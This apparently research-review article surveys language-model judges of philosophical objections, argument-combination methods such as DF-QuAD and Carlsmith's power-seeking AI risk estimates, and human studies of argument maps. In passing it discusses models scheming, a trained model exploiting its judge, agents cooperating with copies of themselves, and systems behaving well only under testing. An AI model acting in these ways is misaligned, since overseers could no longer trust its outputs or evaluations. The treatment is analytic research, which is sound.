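| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

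The objection to premise 1 fails because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could still accept it. Opus 4 correctly described the premise as grammatically descriptive, but then wrote that it "smuggles in normative content" through what she believes.

This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of how models fail, by reaching a wrong conclusion without much thinking. Worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors. The two objections begin with almost the same sentence and sound equally confident, so a mapmaker who skimmed them could easily make the same mistake.

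### How the experts rated, and how well they agreed

Except for some early objections, the experts were not told who or what had written the objections they rated, though they could often recognise a language model's style. Rating a short position and objection took about 5–15 minutes, so one expert would need 25 to 75 hours to rate a map with 300 objections. A reliable judge model would therefore be very useful.

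When two people's ratings were far apart, they discussed the difference. Either could then add a new rating if the other had pointed out something they had missed. The dataset also keeps the original ratings.

To measure how closely raters agree, four people independently rated the same 52 objections, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps between scores, with about half the weight on the overall score. The raters' initial scores were between 0.08 and 0.13 away from the group's final average, while scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time, were 0.17 away.

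That comparison favours the people, since the final average includes their own revised ratings. Comparing against the first ratings of Emery Cooper, the paper's lead author, avoids most of this problem. Three of the other raters differed from Cooper by an average of 0.14 to 0.16, while GPT-5 differed by 0.20 to 0.21 on the same objections. So in 2025 the best model matched an expert slightly less closely than other experts did.

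Cooper also rechecked most of the test ratings before the meetings, which reduced their average distance from the final average from 0.12 to 0.08. Cooper could see judge models' ratings while doing this, but they seemed to help little beyond the rechecking itself.

Discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to 0.3 or less, but three remained. One was about how to interpret a text. Another concerned the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. A critic of this claim compared someone born without legs to someone whose government had removed their legs soon after birth, and thought it odd to say that only the second person is unfree to walk. Cooper gave this objection 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The raters differed in how compelling they found the comparison.

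The last disagreement was about a proposal to make every neighbourhood match the country's ethnic mix, by force if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have considered this objection.

### Scoring a judge model

The average overall rating in the 2025 version was only a little above 0.3, which makes some obvious ways of scoring a judge model misleading. For example, a judge that gave every objection the average rating would have had a lower average squared error than all but a few of the leading models.

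Cooper and colleagues therefore also checked whether judges put objections to the same position in the right order. A judge loses nothing for a pair in the right order. For a pair in the wrong order, it loses the difference between the expert's two ratings, and for a tie it loses half of that. The ranking loss is the average over all the pairs for a position, and then over all the positions. Suppose an expert and two judge models rate three objections to the shutdown argument:

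| | Expert | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First objection | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Second objection | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Third objection | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Each judge gets one of the three pairs wrong. Judge A reverses the second and third objections, which the expert considered almost equally good, so its loss is 0.02 ÷ 3, or 0.007. Judge B ranks a mediocre objection above the best one, so its loss is 0.45 ÷ 3, or 0.15. Weighting each error by the difference between the expert's ratings makes sense because a difference of 0.02 may well be noise.

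GPT-5 had the lowest ranking loss of the 42 models in the 2025 paper, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Models with stronger general abilities mostly did better. Letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference, possibly because companies mainly train that kind of reasoning on mathematics and coding.

The paper lists several limits. Many positions had only one objection, or only bad ones, which made the ranking loss noisy. Long objections written by the team were almost always strong, and model-written objections were disproportionately weak, so a judge could do well by recognising style. The most serious limit is that Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections, and only a minority had a second rater.

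The ranking loss also never compares objections to different positions, so it can't show whether a judge would find the best objections on a whole map. The current leaderboard instead uses the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. This measure does reflect differences between positions, but a judge's score wouldn't change if all its ratings were 0.2 too high. Anyone who plans to keep only the objections above some cutoff should therefore first check the cutoff against a few human ratings.

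### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026. The ACCoRD consistency test and DTBench, a test of decision theory, make up 20% each. Random guessing scores 0 on the index. Human ratings are noisy, so the team expects even an ideal judge to score only about 85 on LMCA. The highest score they expect on the index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

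As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, without levelling off. The team loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year after August 2026. Companies have released stronger models since August, so the best score is probably higher now.

DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions, with correct answers, about situations where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40% right. Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so the test no longer separates the best models well.

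Another 130 questions in DTBench ask about attitudes and don't count towards the score, because they have no agreed answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an example from a similar set of questions, in which two exact copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some decision theorists say the agent should betray its copy, because its choice can't affect what the copy does, while others say it should cooperate, because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice.

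A near-perfect DTBench score makes models look closer to the maximum score for judging arguments than they are. If Opus 5 did about as well on DTBench as Fable 5, it earned about 54 of the roughly 71 points attainable on the other two tests, or 76%, compared with 81% for the index as a whole.

The index doesn't yet measure how well models write objections, but Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing this. One model writes a new objection to a position that already has several rated ones. A judge model then rates the new objection, using the rubric and the earlier objections with their ratings. The team reports that these ratings are fairly accurate. A mapmaker could do the same by rating three objections to a claim by hand and giving them to the judge model before it rates the rest.

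Not everyone wants these scores to rise. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that today's somewhat misaligned models don't scheme in large part because they are weak at conceptual reasoning.

### Training a small judge

Researchers can also use expert ratings to train a judge model. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, which is small enough to retrain cheaply. The model rated each objection from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it assigned to each one. Training moved those probabilities towards the expert's rating. The researchers did this five times, splitting the data differently each time, and tested the model on objections it hadn't seen in training.

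Its ranking loss fell all five times. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. In one of the five tests, the researchers looked at the worthless ones, which an expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| | 58 model-written | 42 human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before training | 0.72 | 0.62 |
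| Rated 0.9 or above before training | 29% | 10% |
| Rated 0.9 or above after training | 0% | 0% |

One explanation for the gap between 29% and 10% is that the untrained model overrated fluent, confident writing. But LMCA used judge models to choose which model-written objections to include, and some were included because the judges overrated them. The dataset may therefore contain more weak objections that sound plausible than a language model would normally write.

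The model might have improved only by learning to distrust the style of model-written objections. To check, the researchers had the objections reworded, and the improvement remained. The model therefore hadn't just memorised the original wording, but it could still have relied on cues that survive rewording. Length is an obvious candidate, because the team's own long objections were almost always strong and a reworded objection is usually about as long as the original. Padding some worthless objections and shortening some good ones would show whether length affects the ratings.

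The trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five tests on Mandarin translations. The researchers probably stopped training too early. On one split of the data, training four times as long reduced the ranking loss from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

That longer run used only 262 rated objections. At 5–15 minutes each, one expert could rate that many in about 22 to 66 hours, so a research group could realistically train a judge on its own standards. The judge would be most useful for throwing out bad objections, as there is less evidence that it could tell good ones from excellent ones. Training another model to write whatever this judge rates highly would be risky, because that model might learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The researchers expect this to be a major problem.

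### Whose standards?

A judge model with a perfect LMCA score would agree with the experts, but the experts could be wrong. There are also very few of them, and they have a lot in common. In the August 2026 release, Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. Most of the other raters are co-authors who work on the same questions. If they all trust a certain kind of thought experiment too much, a high-scoring judge model will reproduce the error, and high agreement between raters will make it harder to notice.

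Cooper and colleagues argue that people can agree about an argument without agreeing about its conclusion. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong an objection was despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Raters also disagreed much more often about what a text meant than about philosophy. The team thinks rating arguments instead of conclusions makes the results substantially less subjective, though not completely objective, and accepts that other raters might have produced different results.

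This is a reasonable answer, but the evidence for it comes from the same small group. The five raters in Drucker and Mahowald's counterexample game agreed with each other much less, but they had a different task and gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the LMCA raters may have agreed because they had a good rubric or similar backgrounds, and only the rubric would help a different group.

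Even the ratings for Aunt Dahlia are open to dispute. A defender of the argument could say that "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" is an ordinary factual claim about her reliability, even though some of her beliefs are about morality. This defence may well fail, but a philosopher who accepted it would rate the objection to premise 2 far below 1.00. Three ratings from close colleagues aren't enough to estimate how many philosophers would accept it.

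Another approach does without expert ratings. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine language models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. A judge model identified the kind of argument each model had used, such as an argument from consequences, and asked that model the standard critical questions for that kind of argument. Two judge models then rated whether the answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. A utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism could both do well on this test.

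The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. This agreement is less impressive if most defences passed, because the judges would then often agree by chance. They may also share blind spots, so this method could replace the standards of a few experts with those of two language models. A model can also defend a false view skilfully, so a successful defence doesn't show that the view is true.

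Shared background probably matters most when raters decide whether a position already takes an objection into account. Consider again the objection that developers choose what to train AI systems for, so the systems' goals won't resemble a random draw. An alignment researcher who has read many replies to it might assume that anyone making the shutdown argument has already considered it, and give the objection a low score. A machine-learning engineer who hasn't read them might find it decisive. Both could be following the rubric correctly. A map can reduce this problem by showing the known replies under the objection, so both raters judge the same exchange. Cooper and colleagues also trace many of their disagreements to positions that came with too little context.

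A more informative test would have people who accept the shutdown argument and people who reject it rate the same objections separately. If the ratings differed no more between the two groups than within them, like-minded raters would be much less of a concern. If they differed more, each group could train a judge model on its own ratings. The mapmaker could then start with the objections that the two models rate most differently, since some of those are probably close to a crux.

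## Combining many arguments into one judgement

Even when every objection on a map has a rating, the ratings must be combined to reach a verdict on the main conclusion. Several kinds of calculation can do this, but they handle weak, repeated and related arguments differently, so the same map can lead to opposite verdicts. On questions with known answers, language models using these calculations have not been reliably more accurate than models asked directly. Using the calculation to find which premises matter most is probably safer than trusting the number it produces.

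### Which arguments survive

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to evaluate a debate using only the record of which arguments attack which. The most cautious version works in rounds. Accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject everything those arguments attack, and repeat with whatever is left. A short debate might contain these four arguments:

- A. The shutdown argument.
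- B. Developers choose what to train for, so systems' goals won't resemble a random draw. (Attacks A.)
- C. Developers can't check which goal a system has learned. (Attacks B.)
- D. Tests before deployment reveal which goal a system has learned. (Attacks C.)

| Arguments so far | Accepted | Shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Survives |
| A, B | B | Fails |
| A, B, C | A, C | Survives |
| A, B, C, D | B, D | Fails |

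Each new reply changes the verdict, so the verdict depends on who replied last. Suppose C and D attack each other, because a system might behave well only while people are testing it. The cautious version then accepts none of the arguments. A bolder version lists the positions someone could consistently defend, which here are A with C, and B with D. This is more useful because it shows the dispute depends on whether tests can reveal a system's goal.

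Repeating an argument in these graphs doesn't change the verdict. Ten copies of B have the same effect as one, and C defeats them all. But a weak objection counts as much as a strong one, and defeats its target if nobody answers it. This is a serious problem when a language model produces the objections. A mapmaker could leave out every objection rated below 0.5, but then the verdict might depend on whether a judge model rated a single objection 0.49 or 0.51.

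### Graded strength

Other methods avoid the cutoff by giving each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1, then adjusting it for the arguments that support or attack it. One common rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate":

1. Combine the attackers. Subtract each one's strength from 1, multiply the results together, and subtract the product from 1.
2. Combine the supporters in the same way.
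3. Find the gap between the two totals. If the supporters are ahead, move the claim up by that fraction of its distance from 1. If the attackers are ahead, move it down by that fraction of its distance from 0.

Suppose a claim starts with a score of 0.5 and has one supporting argument with a strength of 0.8 and one attacking argument with a strength of 0.6. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's score rises by 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.60. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) count a claim as true if its final score is above 0.5, so this one counts as true.

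Now suppose somebody adds a paraphrase of the attacker, also with a strength of 0.6. The attackers' total becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84, which is 0.04 more than the supporter's. The claim falls 0.04 × 0.5 below its starting strength of 0.5, to 0.48, so the verdict reverses even though the paraphrase makes no new point.

Weak arguments also add up. Five attackers with a strength of 0.3 each have a combined strength of 0.83, enough to outweigh the supporter. This is reasonable if they describe five separate problems, but a language model asked for five objections may give the same objection five times. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models discussing a question frequently repeat each other, so its system discards any argument whose wording is too similar to an earlier one. This should catch most paraphrases, but it can miss two differently worded objections that rely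 on the same premise.

On a larger map, the calculation starts at the bottom. If a reply with a strength of 0.5 attacks the original attacker, the attacker falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the claim rises to 0.75. Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening an argument on the claim's side can never lower the claim's final score. This makes the map easier to correct, because a critic knows which way each change can push the result.

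DF-QuAD works badly if a mapmaker enters premises that depend on each other as separate supporters. The shutdown argument needs the premise that advanced AI systems will be agents with goals. Suppose a reader gives that premise a strength of 0 and the other two premises 0.9 each. DF-QuAD combines them into a support of 0.99 and raises the conclusion from 0.5 to 0.995, although the argument has failed. The mapmaker should instead enter the whole argument unit as one supporter, with a low strength if any premise is doubtful.

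The final score is also not a probability, so claims that score 0.60 need not be true 60% of the time. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 as the dividing line without testing alternatives.

### Multiplying premises

Probabilities have a clearer meaning, and they suit arguments whose conclusion depends on every premise being true. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives six premises about what will happen by 2070 and assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

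| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
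| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

This multiplication works even if the premises aren't independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. For example, the 40% for loss of power is Carlsmith's estimate for a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who instead estimated the probability of losing power from today's standpoint, then multiplied it by the other figures, would count the same doubts twice.

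*Context and Theoretical Foundations* gives six figures whose product is 6.4%, but they are not the ones in Carlsmith's report. The report's figures may explain a contradiction in the network that AMTAIR built from this argument, which gave a 20.8% chance that humanity permanently loses power but a 5% chance of catastrophe. In the report, the probabilities of the first three premises multiply to 20.8%, and those of the first five multiply to 5.4%, which fits the network's 5%.

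In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this doesn't give new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed. Small changes in several premises could account for much of the increase, since adding five percentage points to each one raises the overall estimate from 5.1% to 8.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

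### Do long chains push estimates down?

Critics of such calculations warn of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Carlsmith acknowledges three ways this could happen. People may underestimate how much they would have learned if the earlier premises had come true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. And the conclusion might be true even if a premise is false, so the product is only a minimum for the conclusion's probability.

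The reluctance to assign high probabilities can have a large effect. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can't give the conclusion more than 26% with six premises, or more than 7% with twelve. A person could therefore make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument for it into enough premises.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. His version of the argument has three premises, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The number of premises doesn't seem to explain most of this gap, because Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. This is a weak test, since Carlsmith was used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep the versions consistent. Still, Carlsmith and Soares disagree sharply about the premises.

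However, Carlsmith points out that having fewer premises can hide how many things must go wrong before a catastrophe happens. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Carlsmith's argument requires all six conditions to hold, while a later one by Soares lists several conditions that could each cause a catastrophe alone. Soares's structure can also bias people. If there are six independent routes to catastrophe and someone is reluctant to put any of them below 10%, the total will be at least about 47%. Comparing the answers from both structures is a sensible check.

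Combining several people's answers can also produce inconsistent probabilities. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, to assess Carlsmith's six premises. Their combined probabilities for the individual premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their combined probability for all six being true was 1%.

A group's average probability for a conclusion can differ from the one its average premises imply, even if every member is consistent. Suppose one person gives each of two independent premises a 90% chance and another gives each a 10% chance. The chance that both premises are true is then 81% for the first person and 1% for the second, which average 41%. Averaging their answers for each premise first gives 50% × 50%, or 25%, because it ignores that the same person doubted both premises. A group should therefore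 calculate each person's probability for the conclusion before averaging.

### One argument counted three times

Probabilities can also combine separate arguments for the same claim. This is easiest with odds. A claim with even odds has a 50% chance of being true. An argument that favours it three to one multiplies the odds by three, which brings the chance to 75%. If three such arguments are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27, which brings the chance to 96%.

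If the three arguments restate a single argument, the chance should stay at 75%. Treating them as independent wrongly reduces the remaining doubt from 25% to under 4%.

Arguments for the same claim usually overlap in part. Three researchers might argue that AI systems will resist shutdown, one from economic theory, one from evolution and one from experiments with game-playing programs. If all three arguments assume that advanced systems will have goals in the strict sense, all three fail if that assumption is wrong. Suppose the first argument puts the odds of the claim at three to one, and each of the others multiplies those odds by only 1.5 for somebody who has already accepted the first. The combined odds are then 3 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 6.75 to one, which is a probability of about 87%.

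Each new argument should be judged by how much it adds to the ones already counted. On a tree-shaped map, a premise that two arguments share appears in two places, so the mapmaker should give both copies the same label. ACH has a similar weakness, since an analyst who enters the same evidence on two rows counts it twice. A review of AI-written research also has this weakness if the errors in the research have a common source.

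The three-to-one figure is a guess, as any such number for a philosophical argument would be. But that uncertainty doesn't explain the difference between 75% and 96%, because both percentages assume the same three-to-one figure.

### Does the structure improve a model's answers?

Researchers have tested graded maps on questions with known answers. Freedman and colleagues asked language models to judge whether claims were true. The model wrote one argument for the claim and one against it, and in a deeper version did the same for each of those arguments. It then gave every argument a starting strength, and DF-QuAD produced the verdict. This is how GPT-4o did on 500 medical claims, half of them true:

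| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 85% |
| Reasoning step by step, then answering | 85% |
| Arguments, with the model's own starting score for the claim | 83% |
| Same, with the deeper version | 80% |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74% |
| Same, with the deeper version | 76% |

Accuracy fell from 83% to 74% when the claim started at 0.5 and only the arguments could affect the verdict, so much of the accuracy seems to have come from the model's initial opinion. Smaller models gave mixed results. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini did slightly better with arguments (81%) than when it answered directly (78%), but arguments made it slightly worse on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

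A later system, ArgEval, draws general maps from written guidelines, then removes the arguments that don't apply to a particular case. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, tested it on 360 descriptions of patients with an aggressive brain tumour. The system scored nine treatments from 0 to 1 for each patient, and they checked whether each score matched a label of "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended".

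With the model gpt-oss-20b, plain prompting matched 87.8% of the labels, more than any of the eight versions of ArgEval, which ranged from 44% to 85%. With Qwen3-30B, the best version of ArgEval matched 88.2%, compared with 86.3% for plain prompting. However, this second comparison favours ArgEval, because its best version was picked from eight after seeing the results.

The scoring was also lenient. A "recommended" treatment matched any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" matched 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" matched 0 to 0.5. Under the scoring as described, a system that always answered 0.5 would have matched every label. This may have helped the versions that started every treatment at 0.5, which usually did better. But with Qwen3-30B, the best version also ranked the treatments better than plain prompting did, and giving every treatment 0.5 can't produce a good ranking.

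ArgEval also needs much less computation per patient once it has drawn the maps, and when a doctor corrects a general map, the correction applies to later patients as well.

ARGORA has the most favourable results. Three instances of GPT-4o mini, acting as experts, propose answers and argue about them, and DF-QuAD scores each answer. Jin and colleagues compared ARGORA with four plain methods, in which they asked the model once or took the majority of three answers, each with and without instructions to reason step by step.

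| Test | Best plain method | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| Medical exam questions | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Common misconceptions | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Murder mysteries | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Tracking where objects are | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Assigning people to teams | 54.8% | 56.4% |

ARGORA did better on four tests, worse on two and equally well on one. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Asking the same model three times instead of once changed its score on common misconceptions by more than three points, even with randomness set as low as possible. That setting also makes repeated answers nearly identical, so the majority votes had little variety to draw on. The gain on misconceptions is harder to dismiss. When the experts disagreed, the arguments changed more answers from wrong to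 right than from right to wrong on six of the seven tests.

The scoring rule also affects accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, switching from DF-QuAD to another rule raised ARGORA's accuracy to 48%, but the researchers identified the best rule by checking the answers. This method won't work for conceptual questions, which have no answer key.

These systems mostly used small or old models. Stronger models would write better arguments, but they would also give better direct answers, so it isn't clear which method would do better. The tests also don't measure how much a map helps a person see why a model reached its verdict.

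### Do models follow the formal rules themselves?

A model might not need the calculation if it already weighed a debate the same way. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested this with online debates and the jury arguments in *Twelve Angry Men*. Four models read the arguments as a dialogue, without being told which ones supported or attacked which, and ranked them. The researchers compared these rankings with those that QuAD, the forerunner of DF-QuAD, calculated using the support and attack links.

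With simple instructions, the average correlation was only 0.11. With worked examples showing how to identify the links, it rose to 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play. The models did worse on the longer acts. For the one model tested this way, rearranging the arguments changed its ranking and lowered the correlation, even though the links between them stayed the same.

The models could have judged well and still had a low correlation with QuAD, because the researchers gave every argument the same starting strength, so QuAD ignored how good each one was. A silly argument that nobody answered could rank above an excellent one with a single weak objection, and a sensible judge would disagree with that ranking. Even so, the result is another reason to have software apply the rule to a finished map, though newer models might differ from the four tested.

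### Changing one premise at a time

Carlsmith hoped mainly to support productive debate, not to promote a specific number, and reports that the central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on mood. A map can support that debate by showing what would happen to the total if one person adopted another's view of a single premise. Here Carlsmith's original figures are replaced, one at a time, with those of the superforecasters:

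| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. The biggest disagreement is about whether serious damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. Replacing Carlsmith's probability for that premise with theirs divides the overall probability by eight, whatever the other five probabilities are. This ratio is therefore more stable than the overall probability, which changes whenever anyone revises any premise.

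Whether a premise is a crux also depends on the decision. Suppose a funder using Carlsmith's figures would pay for a precaution if the risk were at least 1%. Only the premise about losing power could change that decision by itself. If the threshold were 3%, any of the last three premises could. The funder can learn this from the table without settling on one estimate of the risk.

Software can do the same with graded maps. ARGORA removes each argument in turn and recalculates the result. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web application where users can change an argument's starting strength with a slider, or add their own argument, and see the new verdict. For the shutdown argument, a researcher could lower the starting strength of the premise that trained goals resemble a random draw and see whether any other branch of the map still supports the conclusion.

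An influential premise is most useful if people might be able to learn more about it. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a 2024 study in which experts chose forecasting questions whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk. These questions were nine times as informative as standard ones. Researchers can similarly favour conceptual premises where they expect a new argument or experiment to change somebody's mind.

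Changing one thing at a time can miss the importance of a premise that several arguments share. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has two supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.9. DF-QuAD puts the claim at 0.995. Removing either argument lowers it only to 0.95, so neither looks important, but removing both returns it to 0.5. If both arguments assume that advanced AI will have goals in the strict sense, that assumption is the crux. To test it, the mapmaker has to change it everywhere it appears, including in arguments that rely on it without stating it.

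## How people use a machine-built map, and the errors it can hide

A machine-built map is useful only if its readers can tell which parts to trust. In the most direct test so far, people caught more of a language model's mistakes on hard verbal puzzles when they saw its reasoning as an argument map than when they read it as text. Seeing the case against an answer as well as the case for it also seems to help, though less consistently. But these experiments used questions with known answers. On a conceptual question, a map that similar models have drawn, critiqued and graded could contain serious errors that neither the models nor the reviewers detect.

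### GroundWork and its four experts

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a mapping system in which a language model can propose changes to the user's map, but only the user can accept them. The user uploads documents, and the model sorts the arguments in them into Toulmin's six roles, such as claim, warrant and rebuttal. The user then builds a working map by copying these items, writing new ones, or asking the model for suggestions. Every item has a record of its origin, so a reader can trace it to a passage in a document. The system labels a warrant as inferred if no document states it.

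One of the team's examples shows why the label is useful. A researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. GroundWork finds sixteen items in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from four studies in mice. The claim therefore depends on the unstated warrant that results in mice carry over to people. A trial in patients had found no benefit. On a map of the shutdown argument, the premise that training gives AI systems goals that resemble a random draw would probably get the same label.

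Vink and colleagues recruited a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist through their own contacts and showed each of them the system in a video call of about an hour. Each call included a guided demonstration and questions about how the expert normally works. The experts recognised claims, evidence and counterarguments from their own work. But the lawyer pointed out that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs rulings from lower courts, which a line marked "supports" doesn't show. The analyst was reluctant to let the system sort documents because sorting them was "my way of learning to understand those documents".

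Four people can reveal what a system lacks, because even one lawyer can explain what lawyers need, but they can't show that it improves anyone's conclusions, especially when nobody did the same task with and without it. Vasileiou and colleagues, who favour such systems, list basic questions that researchers still need to answer, including whether inspecting and correcting a machine's arguments takes longer than working alone, and whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors.

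The analyst's worry also limits what we can learn about machine-built maps from the teaching studies. Students in those courses drew maps themselves, and someone who only reads a finished map may miss much of the benefit.

### Maps compared with text

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested finished maps on 204 people in the United States. Each person answered fifteen puzzles, saw a language model's reasoning about each one, and could then change their answer. The puzzles were either verbal, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues, or visual, such as completing a pattern of shapes. Some people saw the reasoning as an argument map, and others saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. For five of the puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

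| Effect of the map, compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning | 14 points less often | No clear difference |
| Rejected wrong reasoning and found the right answer | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejected correct reasoning | No clear difference | 19 points more often |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |

The benefit on verbal puzzles came entirely from the hard ones, where people followed wrong reasoning 20 points less often. Wang and colleagues think the map worked because each box held one inference that people could check against the clues. On visual puzzles, people had to translate the boxes back into shapes.

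This is encouraging because conceptual arguments are more like the verbal puzzles. The benefit also seemed to go mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard, as alignment researchers presumably do. However, maps also made those people more likely, relative to other participants, to reject correct reasoning. On the hard verbal puzzles, the overall share of good decisions rose by only about six percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant.

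Diagrams also helped in an experiment with school mathematics. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find planted errors in worked solutions. The detection rate was 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the calculation and 73.5% with plain text. But it was 80.6% with interactive text, which had coloured highlights and buttons for moving through the steps, so more than half of the improvement may have come from those features rather than the diagram. Nine in ten solutions in the collection contained an error, so the task was very different from looking for a few mistakes in a mostly correct map.

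### The case for, and the case against

A map can also help by putting objections next to the claims they attack. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested what happens when people see only one side. They gave groups of about 25 high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong.

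| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, is about seven judgements and could easily be chance.

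*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Everyone could talk to a chatbot and knew it was usually right. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. This half did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but overall their accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others' did, and their stated probabilities were less accurate.

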